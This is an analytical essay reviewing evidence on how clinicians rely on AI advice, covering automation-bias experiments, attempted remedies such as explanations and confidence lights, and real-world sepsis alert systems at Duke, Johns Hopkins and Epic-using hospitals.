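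Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined which radiologists benefit from AI. The two papers share several authors and use the same 324 patients, so they are not independent evidence. Yu and colleagues measured the error of 140 radiologists as the difference between the probability each one gave and the correct probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, some radiologists improved by as much as 1.4 points and others got worse by as much as 1.3.

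Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain from AI. Yu and colleagues also found no significant link between skill and improvement when they measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another. If they had used the same readings to measure both, weaker radiologists would have appeared to gain most, because a radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI.

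The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors rose by 16.8 points. AI errors that large were rare, occurring in 371 readings, compared with 176,130 readings in the most accurate group. The experiments therefore found both under-reliance and over-reliance among radiologists doing the same task with the same software, since they gave the AI too little weight overall but still followed some of its worst mistakes.

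### Physicians who could see the results

Most of these experiments never tell clinicians whether the advice was right, so they don't show whether doctors would correct their trust after seeing what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision to treat or not, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

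In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterward they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5 after seeing 60 results that contradicted it.

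The false labels partly came true because more of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" got the drug. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who remembered how each group had fared would think the AI was right. The physician could discover the error only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

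The second experiment, with 118 physicians, ruled out that explanation. The drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. A typical physician left about 25 of the 60 patients untreated and would have seen about 18 of them get better. Even so, the physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others, when the correct answer was 0. Vinas and colleagues did not ask this group how reliable the AI was, so the finding that physicians kept rating it as reliable applies only to the 105 in the first experiment.

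In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Internet volunteers had behaved in much the same way in an earlier version that did not describe the labels as coming from an AI. Both results support Zwaan's point that people may defer to an authoritative label, whatever its source. Vinas and colleagues add that deference may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to think the system was experimental. That could justify following the labels at first, but it does little to justify misjudging the drug after 60 patients.

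### Whether experience helps

Expertise was the factor examined most often in the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. The results vary with the outcome measured.

| Outcome | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Gain in performance from AI | Similar for experts and nonexperts in 9 studies, larger for nonexperts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | Lower among experts in 4 studies, no relationship in 1 |
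| Agreement with the AI's recommendations | Lower among experts in 5 studies, no clear relationship in 5 |
| Following wrong advice | Less common among experts in 2 studies |

Experts often trust AI less and may resist its mistakes better. The evidence that they resist mistakes better is thin, though it fits the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, which had too few readers for the review to include. In the mammogram experiment, even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong.

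Resisting wrong advice does not guarantee a larger benefit from AI, because wary experts reject right advice too. In the ear study, professors adopted the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 80% to 84% for doctors in training. When the professors rejected it, they were right only 42% of the time. In the Barrett's study, experts were more likely than nonexperts to abandon a right answer that the AI had supported. This may be why Yu and colleagues found no link between experience and benefit. Their AI was usually close to the truth, so resisting large errors would seldom have mattered.

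Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be naturally appropriate across whole groups, because those who have least to gain from AI also trust it least. This is plausible when experts are about as good as the software, but less so as the software improves, since an expert whom the AI clearly outperforms has a lot to gain and may still be the most reluctant to take its advice. They also caution that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

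### What an experiment leaves out

These experiments are especially useful because they can establish cause. When the same reader judges the same scan with and without a false mark, or when physicians are randomly assigned to receive flawed advice, a large difference in their decisions is hard to explain by anything other than the advice. However, the experiments show this effect only on individual clinicians' decisions about individual cases.

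The planted errors are also far more common than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammogram experiment, and half of the AI-assisted vignettes in Jabbour's experiment included biased predictions. We can't simply scale the results down, because clinicians may behave differently when errors are rare. They might grow suspicious after several bad suggestions in an hour, or stop checking after months of good ones. The mix of patients matters too. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists reading a test set with many cancers, without AI, caught many more of them and raised many more false alarms than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women.

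A radiologist might take less care with a vignette than at work because a mistake can't hurt a patient, or more care because researchers are watching. It therefore isn't clear which way the experimental setting biases the results.

The experiments also leave out colleagues. A second reader might have caught some of the cancers that the AI and the first reader both missed, and a doctor might have questioned a nurse who passed on a false alarm. Few experiments reproduce the workload of a busy shift. An editorial on Jabbour's study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warned that time pressure would probably worsen automation bias. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a time limit made clinicians without AI less accurate, while those with AI relied on it and matched the accuracy of colleagues who had no limit. Time pressure may therefore increase reliance on AI, with an effect on accuracy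 that depends on whether the advice is right.

The experiments also leave out hospital rules. Participants can reject any of the AI's advice, unlike the cancer nurse in Sacramento who needed a doctor's approval to override a sepsis alert.

An experiment that lasts an hour or two cannot show how reliance develops over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the rejection rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

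## Experiments that try to improve clinicians' use of AI advice

A good remedy for over-reliance makes clinicians reject wrong advice more often without making them reject correct advice more often. A warning on every screen that the software makes mistakes could reduce automation bias but still leave patients worse off if doctors responded by ignoring a model that is usually right. Researchers have tested explanations, signals of the AI's confidence, changes in whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first, and training courses.

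### Explanations

Explainable AI is meant to show clinicians why the software gave an answer so that they can judge whether to accept it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays for diagnosing skin disease from photographs. The simplest gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Another added a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction, and another showed similar images with the same diagnosis. In the last, a language model wrote a few sentences of reasons, such as a mole's irregular border.

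Thirteen of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Ten studies measured trust or similar attitudes, which rose in four, fell in three and did not change in three. A fall can be a good result, and in two of those three studies trust fell when the explanation came with wrong advice. In three other studies, explanations led clinicians to accept wrong advice more often, though two of these still found that explanations improved performance overall.

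An explanation exposes a mistake only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones. If an AI diagnoses pneumonia and its heat map highlights the patient's pacemaker, any doctor can see that something has gone wrong. But if the map highlights a hazy patch of lung, it looks the same whether the haze is pneumonia or fluid from heart failure, and the doctor may take it as further reason to believe the AI. Written reasons can be even more misleading, because a language model can write plausible ones for a wrong answer. When the AI in Xu's study mistook an atypical but harmless mole for melanoma, its explanation cited the mole's symmetry, color and border, which are standard things to check for melanoma.

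Xu and colleagues measured this effect in 623 lay people, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

| Shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
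| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, people who saw written reasons still improved the most on average, by 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for those who saw only its prediction and confidence. However, the differences in overall accuracy between displays were not statistically significant. On these figures, written reasons would lead to lower average accuracy than the prediction and confidence alone only if the AI were wrong more than about 42% of the time.

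The study's 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph alone. The plain display helped them most, raising the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 25.8 percentage points. Written reasons raised it by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians check the AI against their own training and so catch bad explanations.

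The results don't establish this. The physicians got only 11.5% of diagnoses right without AI, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would score zero both times. Their larger problem was relying on the AI too little. With its help, they were right only about 33% of the time, when copying its answers would have given about 79%.

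Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists more than a brief answer did in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 participants each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer.

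The list of five brought no significant benefit. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% with the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the AI's mistakes, but their figures give this little support. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists repeated the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the brief answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4's own accuracy to 80%, from 75% with the brief answer. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases that the AI got right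 in every format or wrong in every format, but this removed many of the cases where its advice could make a difference.

Explanations may work better when they use the specialty's own criteria. Two studies tested software that explains its melanoma diagnoses much as dermatologists do. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the software and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not significantly raise their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The more experienced dermatologists gained as much as the others.

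### Signals of confidence

A more direct approach is to tell clinicians which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One of the two groups also got a "nudge", which combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks with a traffic light for each recommendation. Physicians who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

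According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three models are 100% confident, and orange in between. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them had also supplied the original advice.

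If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, it was about 15 points on each. That would be a substantial benefit, but the physicians got both parts of the nudge together, so we can't tell whether the light caused the gain or the reminder alone would have been enough. The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would be in a clinic. GPT-5.1 was rating text that people had altered, and a model may detect someone else's error more easily than one it would make itself. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, in which case all three would assign high confidence to the same wrong answer.

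The meaning of a red light also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones.

| Share of all recommendations that are wrong | Share wrong among those with a red light | Share wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |

In the trial, a physician could treat a red light as a near-certain sign of error. But if a model were wrong 2% of the time, six of every seven red lights would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them. A wrong recommendation with a green light is rarer but more dangerous, because the light gives the doctor a reason not to check. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, for example, showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it indicated high certainty.

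Another option is to hide doubtful predictions. Developers usually assume that a clinician who sees no prediction will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians treating patients described in vignettes. As in the team's 2023 experiment, each patient could have up to three heart and lung conditions at once. After three cases without AI, half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the other half, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The results below cover only the conditions for which the system withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction.

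| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. Missing a treatment can be worse than giving an unnecessary one, for instance when a patient with pneumonia gets no antibiotics.

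The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain part of the difference from the later cases. But the researchers gave the system an advantage by using the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would sometimes show a wrong one.

Some studies of such signals measure only how clinicians feel about the AI. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed the outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The shorter time could mean that they checked the right places more efficiently or that they checked less. The vignette study *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*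 found that extra information about an AI did not significantly change physicians' confidence in their decisions or how effective they thought the AI was.

### Who gives an opinion first

The main argument for asking clinicians to choose a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer is that they can then compare the two. The main objection is that people tend to stick to a first opinion, and so may reject good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, compared two ways of ordering these steps and suggested that AI may help most when it disrupts the radiologist's thinking least.

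Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, addressed a problem found in Goh's trial, where GPT-4 did well alone but hardly helped physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to set out where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and to criticize each diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked through up to six of Goh's vignettes in an hour. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

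Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85% on average. Those who saw it second scored 75% using only ordinary reference sources, then 82% after seeing the advice. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3.0-point difference between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

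Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to their customized version of GPT-4. But their trial had no group using the ordinary version, and their physicians had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

The order also affected the AI. When GPT-4 received the physician's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% without those answers. The answers influenced the model even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard them. Asking the clinician first therefore provides an independent second opinion only if the software keeps the clinician's answer from the model. A simple solution would be to run the model first and hide the result until the clinician has answered.

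Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show which order protects better against wrong advice. Xu's experiment also varied the order and did include planted errors. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both physicians and lay people. But among physicians who got written reasons, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, calls this a weak point in physicians' resistance to AI errors. The abstract of the *Nature Medicine* version, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that seeing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

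The more cautious wording is better. The 153 physicians were spread over eight groups of about 19, so 19 percentage points is roughly four people. The measure of deference is also crude. Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they never gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three such cases. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still be counted as deferential about three times in four. This problem also weakens the study's findings that deferential participants were less skilled to begin with and that medical students deferred more than physicians, because less skilled people are more likely to get those cases wrong, whatever they think of the AI.

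The evidence doesn't favor one order of AI advice and clinician opinion for every use. Seeing the AI's advice first may make people follow it more, which helps when the AI is clearly better than they are, as GPT-4 was on Everett's vignettes. Asking clinicians for their own opinion first makes more sense when they and the AI are about equally good and make different mistakes. Zewe reports that Xu's team favors a version of this, in which the user enters a diagnosis and the AI then points out other possibilities.

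### Training

Courses in using AI might teach clinicians to get better answers from a chatbot, to notice its mistakes, or both. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 58 physicians completed vignettes after training. Those with access to a chatbot scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2), compared with 2 points in Goh's trial, where physicians had no such course.

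Every physician in the trial had received the training, so the trial measured the effect of access to a chatbot, not the effect of training. Its physicians also had much more room to improve than Goh's, who scored 74% without a chatbot. The chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained physicians did not get its full benefit.

There is less reason to think that courses help clinicians resist wrong advice. In Qazi's 2025 trial, physicians who received flawed advice scored lower even though they had taken a 20-hour course. According to the traffic-light trial's registry entry, its participants had also trained for at least 10 hours, and the nudge still improved their scores. Since neither trial had an untrained group, the courses may still have helped. To find out, researchers would have to train a random half of the physicians, then give a random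 half of each group wrong advice. If the training worked, wrong advice would lower the trained physicians' scores less, and they would use right advice at least as well as the untrained physicians.

Jackson and colleagues found little sign that teaching clinicians more about AI is enough to improve their use of its advice. In one study an educational program did not change clinicians' trust, and in two others clinicians who knew more about AI made decisions that were no better or were worse. Experience with AI looks more promising in Jabbour's experiment on withheld predictions. Withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatment by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among the rest. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not design the study to compare these groups.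 Experience may not be enough either, since the physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues misjudged a drug even after seeing 60 results.

### Who decides whether to use a remedy

All of these experiments tested remedies on individual clinicians, but clinicians usually can't put the remedies in place themselves. A radiologist can have the software hide its marks until she has recorded her own reading only if the vendor has built that option and the hospital has turned it on. Qazi's traffic light needs three models to rate every recommendation, two of them from competitors of the company that supplied the advice. Somebody has to pay for the ratings and agree to send patients' details to all three models. A hospital that gave 500 nurses a 20-hour course would have to find cover for 10,000 hours of work.

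Whether a remedy helps also depends on conditions that the researchers chose, such as how often the advice was wrong, what clinicians saw and how much time they had. Everett's physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, and a member of the research team was available to help. A busy emergency doctor may skip the comparison of diagnoses and read only the AI's conclusion. Some remedies would not make sense for some systems. A hospital could not ask nurses for their opinion before every sepsis alert, because the alert is meant for nurses who have not yet thought of sepsis.

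A trial that assigned a remedy to whole hospitals could check how each one set it up and whether staff kept using it. The settings also need to be reviewed after the trial ends. The traffic light turns red when the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. If a ChatGPT update raised that accuracy from 90% to 95% and nobody changed the rule, a recommendation with an average confidence of 93% would change from orange to red, even if the advice was the same. If the hospital kept the old threshold instead, the light would stay orange, but the accuracy figure on the screen would be out of date.

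## Studies of AI systems in use in hospitals and clinics

In a hospital, managers and staff decide who sees the AI's advice, how often it appears and what must happen next, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. Three sepsis warning systems show how much those choices can differ. At Duke, nurses phone doctors about patients at high risk. At several hospitals linked to Johns Hopkins, doctors and nurses answer alerts inside the patient's record. Hundreds of other US hospitals switched on a ready-made model from Epic.

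### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital had already tried one early warning system, and it had failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system's pop-up appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and that staff canceled 86% of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed a smaller share, 63.4%. This is *alert fatigue*, in which clinicians see so many false or redundant alerts that they stop paying attention to any of them.

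In 2016 a group of Duke doctors asked the hospital's innovation institute to help them try again. The team included nurses, doctors, statisticians, engineers and interface designers. It spent about a year assembling data, a year building and testing the model, and six months connecting it to the hospital's records. The doctors said most failures happened after someone had recognized sepsis, because treatment involves dozens of steps within six hours and staff missed some of them. Much of Sepsis Watch therefore tracks treatment rather than predicting sepsis.

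To avoid adding more pop-ups, the team had a rapid response nurse relay the model's alerts to doctors. A patient's card turns red on the nurse's tablet when the risk score passes 60%. At that threshold, about one flagged patient in five has sepsis. The nurse phones the emergency doctor about each flagged patient, and only the doctor can decide to treat. False alarms still take up the doctor's time, and now they take up the nurse's time too.

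The nurses soon added a step of their own, reading the patient's chart before phoning so that they could answer the doctor's questions. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that she would mention the patient's cough and the tests already ordered, to show that this was not a cold call. Others waited for more results because they felt uneasy judging a patient on so little information. In the first weeks, some doctors asked who was calling and worried that they could be sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. The nurses also found it hard to press doctors they had never met.

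A new system disrupts how people in a hospital deal with one another, and someone has to repair those relationships before the system can work. Data & Society, a research institute, calls this *repair work* in its summary of a study by Elish and Watkins. At Duke, a nurse elsewhere in the building was now telling a doctor about the doctor's own patient. The nurses had to handle the difference in rank tactfully on every call, and hospitals seldom notice or reward such work.

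The nurse's call also changes what the doctor is relying on. A Duke doctor who starts treatment after a call has heard both a risk category and an experienced nurse's reading of the chart. An experiment that showed the same doctor only a score would test reliance on the score alone.

The team made no attempt to explain individual scores. Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors routinely act on laboratory tests without knowing how the tests work, that specialists themselves do not fully understand what causes sepsis, and that US rules call for the same treatment whatever the cause. They tried to earn trust in other ways:

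- They tested the model on Duke's own patients against the methods other hospitals used.
- They presented its failures as well as its successes at staff meetings.
- They wrote a one-page sheet, modeled on a drug label, which warned against using the model in intensive care.
- They ran it silently for three months while four clinicians who had helped design it watched the results.
- They set up a monthly committee and an outside safety board, and discussed in advance whether to switch the system off if care did not improve.

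Their conclusion is that trust is "rooted in relationships—not in a technical specification or feature".

Duke's experience shows that a hospital can bring an unexplained model into routine use. It is weaker evidence that relationships matter more than explanations, because everyone at Duke got the meetings without explanations. The people making the argument also built the system, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Several items on their list, such as the local test and the frank account of failures, are really evidence about accuracy.

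Sendak and colleagues say that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how large the adjustment was or whether it was enough.

The nurses praised the accuracy of Sepsis Watch, while the doctors were less enthusiastic and found the calls disruptive. One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he would get a Sepsis Watch call an hour later saying that the patient had tested positive. If he was right, the model's alerts were based partly on his own suspicion that the patient had sepsis.

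The doctors' lower trust may therefore have been appropriate for them, because they had usually examined the patient already and a call added less than it would have for someone who had not. But other differences could also explain it. The project team gave the nurses data on the program's success, whereas several doctors were still asking for such feedback. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, compared with one of the seven doctors. Fifteen interviews are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

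### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used it at a 285-bed community hospital. None fully understood how it worked. TREWS had learned patterns of risk from past patients, but some thought it checked whether readings had crossed fixed limits, as the old pop-up had done. Not fully understanding TREWS did not deter them from using it, and most had no time during a shift to explore the screens that showed which measurements had influenced a score.

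The clinicians learned how the system behaved by watching it with different kinds of patient. They also gave weight to studies of it and to other people's opinions, and many had started using it because a colleague or the head of their department endorsed it. In training sessions they could question the developers and ask for changes to the alert's sensitivity. One clinician wanted to understand the motives behind the tool because "I'm applying the judgment of the creators of that tool." This is close to Nickel's view that clinicians trust designers through their software. Nearly all of this happened when clinicians were not responding to a particular alert, as we would expect from Browne and colleagues' stages of deployment.

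A department head's endorsement is the most direct sign in these interviews that an institution affects trust. Clinicians who rely on it don't have to evaluate the model on their own, which few could do. But their trust is then only as well founded as the department head's, and they may not be able to tell whether the endorsement is based on a good local test or a sales presentation.

The hospital also changed when the alert appeared. Clinicians wanted to check warnings against what they could see at the bedside, so the developers delayed the TREWS alert until there was a sign that an organ was failing. This probably helped clinicians trust the system, because they could confirm more of its alerts. But a later alert is more likely to concern a patient whom someone is already worried about. A hospital that judged its sepsis system by how many alerts clinicians accept could therefore end up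 favoring the alerts that give them the least new information.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 sepsis alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. By comparison, users of most similar systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so they were evidently not accepting the alerts automatically.

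*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that TREWS helps patients. It focuses on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. Among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the rest, after adjustment for how ill the patients were (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

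The study compares patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts were confirmed slowly or not at all, and nobody assigned patients to these groups. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances regardless of the software.

A made-up example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that confirming an alert quickly makes no difference to survival. Of 100 patients with obvious sepsis, 12 will die, and of 100 with vague symptoms, 20 will die. Doctors quickly confirm 70 of the obvious cases but only 40 of the vague ones. Then about 15% of the quickly confirmed patients die, compared with 17% of the others, so the alert appears to save lives even though confirming it quickly had no effect. Statistical adjustment removes this error only if the patient records show what made a case obvious.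 The bias could also go the other way, since doctors may hurry to the patients who look most likely to die.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the TREWS study a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is too strong. The study is good evidence that patients did better when clinicians responded quickly, and moderate evidence that the quick response was the reason. It had no group that could be used to estimate how many of those patients would have been treated as quickly without TREWS.

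Boussina and colleagues instead compared patients in San Diego before and after COMPOSER went live. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower afterward, and staff completed the recommended set of treatments 5.0 percentage points more often. This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of having the system at all, but other changes around the same time, such as in staffing or the mix of infections, could have contributed.

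### The Epic Sepsis Model and ignored alerts

Epic's first sepsis model was used in far more hospitals than Sepsis Watch or TREWS, and where figures have been published, clinicians mostly ignored its alerts. Judging whether they were right to do so requires knowing how good the alerts were when they appeared.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

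They then asked how the result changed if they counted only the scores from before a given moment.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | not given | 5.9% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

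Other writers sometimes misread the AUROC values in the first column as percentages of patients. Mirugwe, for instance, reports that the model identified 87% of high-risk patients, falling to 63% and then 53%. One of these figures also differs slightly from the original AUROC value. The share of cases flagged fell more steeply, from 79% to 20%.

The top row makes the model look better than it is because it includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The bottom row is the relevant one for a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis. At that stage, 5% of flagged patients had it, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert gave the doctor almost no new information.

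One explanation is that the model's scores reflected what clinicians had already done. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. In 85% of the Michigan sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment for possible sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. The doctor at Duke who kept getting calls after ordering blood cultures described a similar problem.

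This is probably only part of the explanation. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of Epic's drop could therefore come from the difficulty of the task, and Mirugwe's claim that Epic's model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology" goes beyond the evidence.

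The results were little better in Houston. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined 145,885 visits made in 2023 to two county emergency departments. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in only 550 of them (7.6%). In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

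The figure critics quote most often for how clinicians respond to the Epic model comes from Yale New Haven Health, where staff acknowledged 13% of its alerts in the first ten months of 2023. The model issued more than 140,000 alerts in that time, or about 460 a day. Jennifer Johnson, a nurse practitioner at Yale, gave these numbers in a talk, according to AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024). AgileMD promotes eCART, the system Yale adopted instead, so it had a reason to publicize the numbers.

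The figure is not unusual, however. *Alert to Action* reports that staff at 14 Ochsner Health hospitals acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% that September. It describes this as among the top tenth of all Epic users.

Such low reliance was probably not a mistake if the Yale alerts were like those in Michigan, which were no better than chance before a doctor suspected sepsis and gave the doctor no new information afterward. Few such alerts were both correct and useful, so ignoring them was rarely under-reliance. It would have done patients little harm and saved time for other work.

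But this does not prove that the staff at Yale exercised good judgment, because no published study has matched the alerts they ignored with patient outcomes. A nurse who considers each alert and dismisses the useless ones would produce the same 13% as a nurse who dismisses nearly all of them by habit. The second possibility is more worrying because that nurse would also miss the occasional alert that could have saved someone.

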